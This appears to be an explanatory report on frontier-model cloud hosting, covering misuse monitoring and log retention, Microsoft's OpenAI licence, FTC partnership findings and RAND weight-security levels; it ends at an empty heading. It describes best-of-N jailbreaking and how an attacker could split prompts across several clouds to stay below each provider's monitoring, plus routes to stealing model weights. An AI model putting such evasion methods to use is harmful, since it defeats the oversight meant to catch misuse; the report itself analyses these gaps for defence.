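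Developers also rent large groups of machines for training and for their own products, without offering anything to the machine owner's customers. Typically, the developer installs its own software, decides who may log in and keeps the logs, while the owner provides the building, power and repairs. Contracts can divide the work differently, for example by having the owner's staff manage the network or the operating system. Anthropic and SpaceX have not described how they divide the work at Colossus.

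A training cluster holds the finished model and earlier versions of it, called checkpoints. Training software saves these at intervals so that a run can restart after a hardware failure. Each checkpoint is a working model, and some date from before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who stole one of those would not need to remove that training.

An air-gapped installation has no connection to the internet. Governments and companies use such systems to keep secret data on their own premises. Google sells one called Google Distributed Cloud, which can run Gemini. Google is then both the developer and the cloud provider, and the customer is the outside party with physical access to the machines that hold the weights. Google can't monitor traffic, shut the model off or update it remotely, so someone has to bring in new software through a controlled process.

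The table compares these arrangements. "Probably" marks a conclusion drawn from who operates the service, where the companies have not stated the point directly.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who administers the model's software | Who can update it | Who can see logged prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, using versions the developer delivers | AWS, for models that require retention |
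| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Probably Google | Google, and probably Anthropic for some models |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Google | Probably Google | Not stated | Google, and possibly OpenAI through automated tools |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic |
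| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic or its landlords | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic or its landlords, possibly AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic or its landlords, possibly Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Rented cluster | The landlord | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
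| Air-gapped installation | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Whoever administers it on site | Probably the customer |

Customers can also keep logs of their own requests under most of these arrangements.

### Who watches for misuse

AWS keeps model developers out of its deployment accounts, which protects customers' privacy but also prevents Anthropic from seeing how people use Claude on Bedrock. A program that checks each request as it arrives can block some misuse without storing anything, but other misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests.

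Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look harmless or like a mistake, but hundreds together are plainly an attack. Anthropic says the same of espionage and extortion campaigns spread over many requests.

For this reason, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required that all prompts and answers for these models be stored for 30 days on every platform, including the clouds where customers could previously insist that nothing be stored. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

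#### Bedrock's two versions of the rule

AWS first applied the rule by requiring customers to switch on a setting called "provider_data_share" before they could use either model, according to an early version of AWS's *Data retention*. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the setting sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them. For earlier models, the data had stayed inside AWS.

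The two companies' accounts of the change conflicted. AWS warned in its launch post that data would leave its "data and security boundary", while Anthropic said that retained data from Bedrock would stay in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both accounts could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. It also argued that the change had removed the main reason to use Bedrock, since many regulated companies had chosen it because developers couldn't see their prompts.

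AWS has since replaced the arrangement. A later version of AWS's *Data retention* calls the old setting "legacy" and says that Bedrock does not share content with developers today. Customers now choose "aws_review", under which AWS stores the data for up to 30 days and carries out any human review itself. (This version comes from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, but its examples use American regions, so the rule presumably applies more widely.)

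The settings run from strictest to most permissive: none, default, aws_review and provider_data_share. Each model has a minimum setting, and AWS blocks a request if the customer's setting is stricter than that. A company that sets its account to "none" can use Claude Opus 4.8, which permits zero retention, but its requests to Fable 5 will fail. If the company changes the setting to "aws_review", Fable 5 will work, and AWS will store the prompts and answers from that model. AWS will still store nothing from Opus 4.8, because that model doesn't require it.

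If someone misuses Opus 4.8 on Bedrock through many small requests, AWS has no stored conversations to compare. Anthropic's rule covers only its most capable class of models, presumably because it considers them the most dangerous.

For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic, but its staff may read only what has been flagged. These rules are exceptions to the zero operator access that AWS otherwise promises on Bedrock, a design meant to keep its staff from seeing customers' data. AWS doesn't say who built the classifiers or whether the model developers can adjust them.

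Developers keep some influence over these rules even though they can't see the data. A customer that wants an exemption from retention for a Claude model needs Anthropic's approval. Under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them supply their own encryption keys and storage for the retained data. Until then, neither AWS nor Anthropic will have stored conversations from these customers to search for patterns.

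#### Google's rules

Google gives developers a larger role in monitoring. For models it designates as "Advanced AI", it stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The category includes every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Both Google and the developers run automated tools over the stored data, and authorised Google employees may read flagged prompts.

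Google also says that customers must allow it to share data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google Cloud. Securosis's explanation for the similar conflict at AWS would also apply here if Anthropic examines the data without moving it.

Google therefore keeps a fuller record of how customers use OpenAI's models on Google Cloud than AWS keeps on Bedrock. If an attacker's prompts never triggered a classifier, Google would still have 30 days of the requests, and a later search could reveal a pattern, while AWS would have kept none of them.

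Google also stores up to 30 days of prompts and answers from a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon model labelled "Cyber Permissive". It exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review by default, but mentions no such exemption for the outside developers' models.

#### Foundry's rules

On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic does the monitoring because it operates the service. When Claude models run on Azure machines, Anthropic stores retained content on Azure, including anything its safety systems have flagged for staff review. Classifier scores, customer identifiers and usage records go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure. Anthropic can therefore follow a pattern of suspicious scores without moving the conversations themselves out of Azure.

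Customers can also ask for zero retention on Foundry, which means Anthropic keeps no prompts or answers after replying. Customers with zero retention must open a separate Azure subscription to use a model covered by the 30-day rule. The Fable and Mythos models on Foundry currently run only in the Anthropic-hosted version, so Microsoft's machines don't have to store their conversations.

#### Attacks spread across several clouds

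Under Bedrock's current rule, an attacker could avoid detection by spreading prompts across several services, and better monitoring by AWS alone could not prevent this. Suppose an attacker sends 300 variations of a prompt to the same Claude model, 100 each through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic can see the 100 sent through its API and may be able to examine the 100 sent through Google Cloud, but only AWS can see the 100 sent through Bedrock. Each company might notice the prompts on its own service, but a more careful attacker could send too few through each one to stand out.

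AWS could reduce the gap by telling Anthropic which accounts it had flagged, or by describing the attack without sharing the customer's text. In its published rules, AWS promises only not to share the stored prompts and answers, and doesn't mention warnings of this kind. AWS also has information that Anthropic lacks, such as a customer's payment history and use of other AWS services, which could help AWS recognise a criminal account sooner.

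## What do the contracts let cloud partners do with the models, and what do they learn?

Microsoft holds a licence to the technology behind OpenAI's models, which lets it do more than run them for customers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described using that technology to improve Microsoft's own products and models. Less is public about what Amazon and Google may do with Anthropic's Claude. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator. Its staff read confidential documents about all three partnerships in 2024 but could publish only part of what they learned.

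### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Until October 2025, Microsoft's rights depended on when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would then have kept the existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. TechRepublic describes a financial test in the old contract as a profitability threshold, but heise's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules* describes it as a revenue mark of $100 billion.

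The two companies replaced these terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would last through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first.

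Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI said these thresholds were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but it published no figures and didn't explain what would happen if Microsoft exceeded a threshold.

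The licence was still exclusive at this stage. On an earnings call the next day, Microsoft told investors that exclusivity would last until AGI or through 2030. When Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the licence remained exclusive and that the process for determining AGI hadn't changed.

Both terms changed two months later. The amendment of 27 April 2026 made the licence non-exclusive, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it also removed the AGI clause. Directions on Microsoft (2026) likewise concludes that the clause no longer applies to the revenue share, because OpenAI's payments now continue regardless of its technical progress.

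| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Yes | Yes, until AGI or through 2030 | No |
| Models and products | Later models at risk once OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Research methods | Microsoft could not use them to build AGI | Until AGI or through 2030 | Not stated |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Reportedly no longer relevant |
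| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not with OpenAI's research | Allowed, with compute thresholds | Not stated |

The last column has gaps because OpenAI's April announcement covers "models and products" but does not mention research methods or compute thresholds. Microsoft may have kept its research rights through 2030 under the earlier agreement, or it may have given them up. Two days after the amendment, Nadella told investors that Microsoft had a royalty-free frontier model "with all the IP rights" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*. "All" could include research rights, but he was answering a question on an earnings call and may not have been speaking with legal precision.

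### Does the licence include the weights?

Microsoft almost certainly had rights to OpenAI's model weights in October 2025. OpenAI announced that month that "research IP", the category of rights that expires early, does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code or fine-tuning code. This exclusion does not remove Microsoft's rights to the weights, and OpenAI confirmed in the same sentence that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". OpenAI's 2023 statement about sharing weights with Microsoft also supports this reading.

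The research category included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, so Microsoft had some right to unreleased models while its research rights lasted. If the April amendment ended those rights, Microsoft may now have a claim only to models OpenAI turns into products.

A right to the weights doesn't prove that Microsoft holds a copy of every model. Neither announcement explains how or how soon OpenAI delivers weights, or which Microsoft employees can use them.

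The announcements don't expressly grant a right to modify the models either, but a right to fine-tuning code would be of little use without one. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Microsoft would fine-tune OpenAI's models and do some "mid-training runs on top of a GPT family" using data that only Microsoft has. Mid-training is a longer stretch of additional training between the original run and the final fine-tuning, and it can substantially change a model's knowledge and abilities. Microsoft would need the weights for this, unless OpenAI ran the training for it.

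By April 2026, Microsoft (2026) was telling investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower its costs. Its two examples were a feature of its Copilot assistant that searches a company's documents in several steps and a research tool that reasons more about harder requests. Microsoft could have built each one by changing the model or by changing only the software around it, so these examples are weaker evidence than Nadella's remarks about training.

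### Training Microsoft's models on OpenAI's

Microsoft develops its own family of models, called MAI, and released seven new ones at its Build conference in 2026. Shortly afterwards, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said that Microsoft had built them from the ground up with "clean lineage" and without distillation (training one model to imitate another). But he also said that "we have all the OpenAI IP" and that some of Microsoft's performance gains came from "RKLD", which he explained as reverse knowledge distillation.

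The abbreviation usually refers to a method based on a quantity called reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The student writes an answer, and the training software looks up how likely the teacher would have been to choose each token. The student's penalty for a token is:

penalty = ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

Suppose the student gives "Sydney" a 60% probability as the capital of Australia, while the teacher gives it 2%. The penalty is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.4, and training pushes the student away from that answer. If both models give a token the same probability, the penalty is zero.

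The method requires the teacher's probability for whatever the student writes. An API typically returns only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Anyone running the weights can calculate the probability of every token, so Microsoft's licence could give it much better material for distillation than an ordinary customer can buy.

Nadella's two statements are hard to fully reconcile. He said distillation came "at the very end", which may mean that Microsoft trains a base model without OpenAI's help and then uses OpenAI's models to finish some versions of it. He didn't say which versions, or whether Microsoft sells them to customers.

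This access had not yet given Microsoft a leading model of its own by late 2025. Patel told Nadella that Microsoft's latest text model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. The ranking may not reflect the value of the licence, because the contract had restricted Microsoft's own AGI research until the previous month and Nadella said he didn't want to spend computing power duplicating OpenAI's work. Microsoft's incentive to build its own models grows as 2032 approaches.

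### What the FTC learned about Amazon and Google

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. The orders covered the contracts, each partner's influence over the other's decisions, internal analyses of competition, the supply of chips and other inputs, and anything the companies had told other governments.

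The companies supplied information through September 2024, and FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025. The commissioners voted 5–0 to release it, though Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part, according to the FTC's press release.

Staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out many passages and attributed most findings to "at least one" unnamed partner. The study is therefore good evidence that certain things happened in at least one of the three partnerships, but it rarely shows which. Staff also did not judge whether anyone had acted illegally.

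FTC staff found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, a category that includes models, training methods and source code. In certain cases the cloud company could also test or commercialise it. Of the three partnerships, one was between Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other two were Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. If "multiple" means two or more, then at least one of Amazon and Google had this kind of access to Anthropic's technology in 2024.

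It's unclear how much that access allowed. A cloud company that sells Claude through its own service needs a copy of the model and permission to commercialise it, and the contract may have granted nothing more. Microsoft has a publicly documented right to use OpenAI's technology in its own development. Amazon or Google may have a similar right to build on Claude, but the published passages of the study don't attribute one to either company.

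### How a partner can learn without stealing

A cloud company can learn a good deal about a competing model through the work it was hired to do. An engineer reading the software that runs the model could see how many layers it has, how it divides work among experts, and which shortcuts make it faster. Without copying the weights, a competitor with these details could copy a design that worked and avoid repeating the experiments that failed.

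People can pass on know-how that isn't in the code. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to spend most of their time on teams at the other. One of the companies described these embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology and intellectual property. Another document proposed that senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning and new architectures. Engineers who return from such a post keep what they learned, even if the contract forbids them to take any files.

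At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote that this could "accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. Staff didn't name the company or report whether it carried out the plan.

Cloud companies also receive business information. At least one received customer counts for its partner's own API and weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A company with these figures can see which of its partner's products sell best and aim its own products at the same customers.

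Cloud companies that run a catalogue of models learn similar information about developers with no special partnership. At least one compared how often customers used its own models and other companies' models, and used the results in business decisions. Staff left open whether cloud companies went on to build models resembling the popular ones. More developers are probably exposed in this way now, because Microsoft's catalogue has grown from nearly 1,700 models in 2024 to more than 11,000, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. Sales figures are private even for the many models in the catalogue whose weights are public.

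Cloud companies can learn a developer's plans several years ahead by designing chips with it. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designers, on future generations of Trainium, and OpenAI tested and helped refine Microsoft's Maia chip. If a developer asks for much more memory on a chip due in three years, the designers can infer that it expects to run larger models or process longer inputs. One cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. Developers also benefit, because they get chips that suit their models. OpenAI said its work with Microsoft would make its models cheaper for customers.

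The internal documents show that cloud companies sometimes entered partnerships in order to learn. One cloud company saw its deal as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another wrote that a partnership would help it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models than it would by waiting for its own to mature. One respondent described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. These quotations show intent at some companies in 2024, but staff did not trace any particular feature of a cloud company's model to its partner.

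### Are there barriers between teams?

A cloud company could reduce the risk by separating the engineers who host outside models from those who build its own. The hosting team would need rules against sharing architecture, code and customer figures, and the company would need records that could reveal a breach.

The FTC study did not establish whether the companies had such barriers. In an accompanying blog post, the FTC listed as a question for future research how cloud companies share information among their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams.

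One cloud company told the press that separate teams handled its investment in the developer and its cloud contract with it. The documents cast some doubt on how much this separation meant in practice. Several companies appeared to treat the investments and cloud contracts as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

A complete barrier between Microsoft's model builders and OpenAI's technology would defeat part of the licence's purpose, since Nadella wants those builders to use the technology. A barrier would make more sense for Claude on Bedrock, because Amazon's hosting team can do its job without telling Amazon's model builders anything.

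Owning part of the developer also gives a cloud company some reason not to harm it. Nadella told Stratechery that "every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well". Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so it would bear part of the loss if it damaged OpenAI's business. But it would keep all the profit from a successful model of its own, and its stake doesn't prevent it from learning how OpenAI works.

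### Which findings later deals have overtaken

According to the FTC study, more than one partnership limited the developer's freedom to work with other cloud companies. At the time, Microsoft was still publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Since then, OpenAI has won the right to sell all its products on any cloud, and Anthropic sells Claude on all three clouds. FTC staff also wrote that both developers had until then used only cloud providers for large-scale computing, but Anthropic now rents machines from SpaceX and is leasing its own equipment.

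At least one contract in the study required equal treatment for the cloud partner. In effect, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own API before the partner's cloud had it, or offer a substantially better model through that API. One cloud company described asking for equal timing, features, pricing, marketing and pay for salespeople. OpenAI still promises to ship new products first on Azure, which is preferential treatment. Anthropic now releases some features through its own services before Bedrock has them, so if its contract with Amazon once required full equality, that term has probably changed or has exceptions.

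Staff's warning about the difficulty and expense of leaving a cloud has held up better. They pointed out that software for Nvidia's chips doesn't run on Amazon's, and that Amazon and Google offer their own chips only through their clouds. They also mentioned egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. As an example of a slow move, they cited OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure and was still changing some public code to "move to azure" 17 months later. That code was for GPT-2, an old model by then, so OpenAI may have moved its important systems much earlier.

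Anthropic can now use several kinds of chip, but its spending commitments have grown. The FTC study cited a 2023 promise to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, and the current minimum is $110 billion by 2036.

Staff also worried that cloud companies might have too little computing power left for developers that weren't their partners. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Capacity was still short in 2026, when Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was turning away new AI laboratories that wanted to rent chips directly, because it needed the capacity for other cloud customers and its own applications and AI research.

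### What the competition authorities decided

In late 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In 2024 it opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and into Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a developer whose chief executive had moved to Microsoft. It had closed all three inquiries by January 2025, according to the FTC study. The European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was checking whether EU merger rules applied to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the French competition authority began a broader inquiry into generative AI the next month.

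The British inquiries used merger law, which is poorly suited to assessing what cloud partners learn. The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if one company gains control of another, or at least material influence over its policy. Amazon can hold non-voting shares in Anthropic and have no seat on its board while its engineers learn how Claude works. So when the CMA closes a merger inquiry, it hasn't decided that the exchange of information is harmless. Other parts of competition law, on agreements between companies and on the abuse of a dominant position, could apply without a change of control. FTC staff noted that partnerships can be preferable to mergers but can also be anticompetitive, depending on the facts.

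A cloud partner can give up formal influence over an AI developer and still learn much of what it learned before. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, a visible sign of influence, in July 2024, when regulators were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said that Microsoft would go on receiving information from OpenAI and that there would be regular meetings with stakeholders.

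### Does ending exclusivity spread the knowledge?

When Microsoft lost exclusivity, it could no longer keep OpenAI's models off other clouds. It still has its licence and the knowledge it had already gained, so the change could only increase the number of companies that know how OpenAI's models work.

How much each cloud partner learns depends on the rights OpenAI grants it. PPC Land points out that OpenAI is now free to give other cloud providers rights comparable to Microsoft's. It doesn't have to, because a company can run GPT-5.5 for customers without any right to study the model or train on its outputs. If OpenAI has given Amazon and Google only the right to run its models, they learn what they can from hosting them, while Microsoft still has the broader licence.

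Suppose OpenAI makes half its cloud sales through Azure, 30% through AWS and 20% through Google. Each company sees in detail only what its own customers buy, so Microsoft has a less complete view of demand than it did when Azure was the only cloud selling the models. Adding clouds doesn't divide knowledge of the architecture in this way, because each host that runs the whole model may learn all of it.

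Microsoft may still be able to work out OpenAI's total sales. OpenAI pays it a fixed percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and the February 2026 joint statement confirmed that the arrangement had always covered revenue from partnerships with other clouds. If the rate were 20%, a payment of $2 billion would imply revenue of $10 billion. Until the payments reached the cap, Microsoft could compare that total with its own sales of OpenAI's models to estimate how much business was going elsewhere.

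Amazon's position has probably improved the most. Its chip designers already worked with Anthropic, and OpenAI's plan to use Trainium gives them a second leading developer to learn from. If both ask for the same change to Trainium, Amazon learns something about where frontier models are heading that neither developer could know from its own work.

This spread of knowledge may be healthy for competition among the clouds. FTC staff were concerned that a partner would learn things its rivals couldn't, and that advantage shrinks when all three large clouds host the same models. But it also leaves developers with more competitors who know how their products work. Smaller developers are even worse off, because they compete with the cloud companies' own models and have no frontier model to learn from in return.

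A developer can reveal less to a cloud partner by running the model itself. Anthropic sells Claude through Microsoft Foundry but runs the inference, so Microsoft can see sales without necessarily seeing the code that runs the model. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the inference. If Anthropic suspected Amazon of misusing what it had learned, Anthropic could move customers to a service it runs itself, but it would still owe Amazon the minimum payments unless it could prove a material breach.

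## How much does each additional host add to the risk of theft?

A developer that places its weights with another cloud company gives thieves another set of buildings, employees and control systems to try. The added risk may be very small if the host is well run, or greater than that of all the other hosts combined if it is badly run. Outsiders can't measure these risks directly, but they can work out what different attackers would need to do, and some cloud providers' security failures are publicly known.

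### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of protecting weights uses terms from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from government national security work, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each class has a matching security level, so a system at security level 3 (SL3) should usually stop attackers in the third class or below.

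| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | What RAND's measures mean for cloud hosting |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | An ordinary cloud data centre is secure enough |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | An ordinary data centre is still guarded well enough, but the weights must be encrypted and the keys managed separately |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | A network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that no other customer shares |
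| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | At least a separate room for the developer's machines, which standard cloud services probably can't offer |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users; not achievable in 2024 |

RAND offers these levels as a guide for security teams, and nobody can be certified against them. Read strictly, SL3 already rules out much of today's cloud hosting. RAND's example of a suitable network is AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, and it says standard AWS is not suitable. SL3 also calls for guards who work for the developer or a specialist security firm, not for the building's owner. RAND also says no third-party service should have access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with Bedrock, where AWS administers the software that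 runs the models.

Another, more lenient SL3 rule requires any supplier whose staff could access the weights to have security as good as the developer's own. A well-protected Bedrock could meet that requirement. At SL4, however, RAND bars third parties from any access to the weights.

SL4 also requires the developer to vet its investors. RAND warns that an investor can promote a collaboration that looks innocent but gives an outsider legitimate access. This warning is harder for Anthropic to act on than for a developer with purely financial backers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing.

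RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against organisations, though not necessarily to steal weights. One method is to take an extra copy, such as a forgotten backup, that is less well protected than the main one, so RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

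It also advises them to reduce the number of people with access. At SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and sending a copy to a new data centre should need approval from several people, including a senior executive. If a developer has 10 people who can copy the weights and each of its three hosts has five, the total is 25, which is over the limit even though no company has more than 10. Some of the experts thought weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

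In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own guess, since companies don't publish the information. If she is right, the developer's own offices may be an easier target than a large cloud company. RAND doesn't expect an SL2 system to withstand dishonest employees, whom it calls one of the biggest risks at that level. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies could adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

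RAND has since extended the scale to the know-how behind training. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways to steal it. The experts they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could often succeed by exploiting people, for example when an employee says too much in conversation. According to the report, weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them. A thief who copies a model from a host may therefore learn something about how to build the next one.

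### Four kinds of attacker

An outsider who breaks into a host has to get past the provider's defences, the developer's, or both. Cloud companies are often good at keeping intruders out, and RAND says that organisations gain a range of protections just by using them. Customers undo some of that protection by making mistakes. RAND cites a public catalogue of security incidents among AWS customers that includes dozens of cases of exposed data, many caused by wrong settings. A developer that runs its own software on three clouds has to get the settings right in three systems.

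A dishonest employee already has some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant danger. The risk depends on how many people could reach a readable copy of the weights, and that number may be tiny even at a company with hundreds of thousands of staff. Recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume, because a spy can pose as a campaigner or a business contact and tell a story that fits the employee's beliefs.

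A US Department of Defense study cited by RAND found that people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. A developer can train its own staff to report such signs, but it has to rely on each host to do the same.

A state can infiltrate a host or compel it to cooperate. RAND gives an example of each from outside AI. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and so gained access to the secrets of dozens of countries that bought them. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. In its estimates, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly. It says that protecting them is much harder in a country whose intelligence services are willing to act against organisations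 on their own soil.

For this kind of attacker, where a copy is stored can matter more than which company hosts it. If a developer adds a second provider in Ohio, where it already has a copy, the same government has power over both copies. But if its existing provider stores a copy in another country, a new government can send officials or soldiers to the data center.

The fourth attacker is the host company itself, acting on its executives' orders. RAND's scale fits this case badly because RAND puts industrial spies in the third class but has in mind outsiders who must find a way in. A cloud company owns the building, employs the guards and keeps the entry records. A company that rents out chips and doesn't develop frontier models has less reason to steal one than Google or Microsoft does, but it may also have less money and experience to keep other thieves out. Choosing such a host could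 therefore reduce a developer's exposure to rivals while increasing its exposure to criminals.

The hosting arrangement also affects these risks. If a cloud company resells a model without hosting it, the developer gains that company's customers without creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen. With developer-operated hosting, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator accounts may be able to reach the copies on every cloud. That wouldn't work on Bedrock, where developers have no access, but AWS's own administrators become a possible route to the weights.

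### Adding up the risks

Because a leak is permanent, one theft does most of the damage. The useful figure is therefore the chance of at least one theft. If the hosts' risks are independent, one subtracts each host's yearly risk from 1 to get its chance of a safe year, multiplies those chances together and subtracts the result from 1:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

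Suppose that each of three hosts has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year. This figure, like the others in this calculation, is only an illustration:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 2.97%

The total is slightly less than 3% because in some unlucky years thieves would succeed at more than one host. If one of the three has a risk of 3%, the total becomes:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 4.93%

The weakest host now accounts for well over half of the total risk. Closing it would cut the risk to 1.99%, while closing one of the better hosts would cut it only to 3.97%. A developer would be slightly safer with three hosts at 1% than with one at 3%, so counting hosts is a poor way to compare developers' risk.

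Small yearly risks also add up. A host with a 1% yearly risk of theft has a 4.9% chance of losing the weights at least once over five years, and three such hosts have a 14% chance between them. But a particular model becomes less valuable during that time as better ones replace it.

The total risk is lower when hosts share causes of failure. Suppose each of three hosts still has a 1% risk of theft, but half of that risk comes from a flaw in a chip they all use. Attackers who exploit the flaw can take the weights from any of the three, so the second and third hosts add nothing to this half of the risk. The total is about 0.5% for the shared flaw plus 0.5% for each of the three hosts' separate problems, or 2%.

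| Illustrative hosts | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| One at 1% | 1.00% |
| One at 3% | 3.00% |
| Three at 1%, independent | 2.97% |
| Three at 1%, half the risk shared | 1.99% |
| Three at 1%, all the risk shared | 1.00% |
| Two at 1% and one at 3%, independent | 4.93% |
| Four at 1%, independent | 3.94% |

Real hosts have many weaknesses in common. RAND describes the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers tampered with one supplier's software and reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments. It also describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including model weights. Clouds that use the affected chips all have the flaw until someone fixes it. The developer is also a shared source of risk, because it keeps the original of whatever it sends to its hosts.

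Shared flaws lower the total risk of theft only when each host's individual risk stays the same. A new flaw in a widely used chip would raise the risk at every host, and the developer couldn't avoid it by switching clouds.

The formula also treats thefts as accidents, although thieves choose their targets. Suppose a skilled group will make one serious attempt, with a 10% chance of success at each of two hosts and a 30% chance at the third. If the group can tell which host is weakest, it will succeed 30% of the time. Closing the two stronger hosts would not reduce that risk, and adding another strong host would not increase it. Real attackers know less than this and can try more than once, so the actual risk is probably between the results of the two calculations. Both support spending money on the weakest host first.

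Copies of the weights in two AWS regions share AWS's staff procedures and much of its software, so a second region probably adds less risk than a second provider would, unless the region is in another country. A new provider has its own identity system, administrators and internal rules. Some of these may be better than the existing host's, but the weights are exposed to the faults of both providers.

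### Security failures at cloud providers

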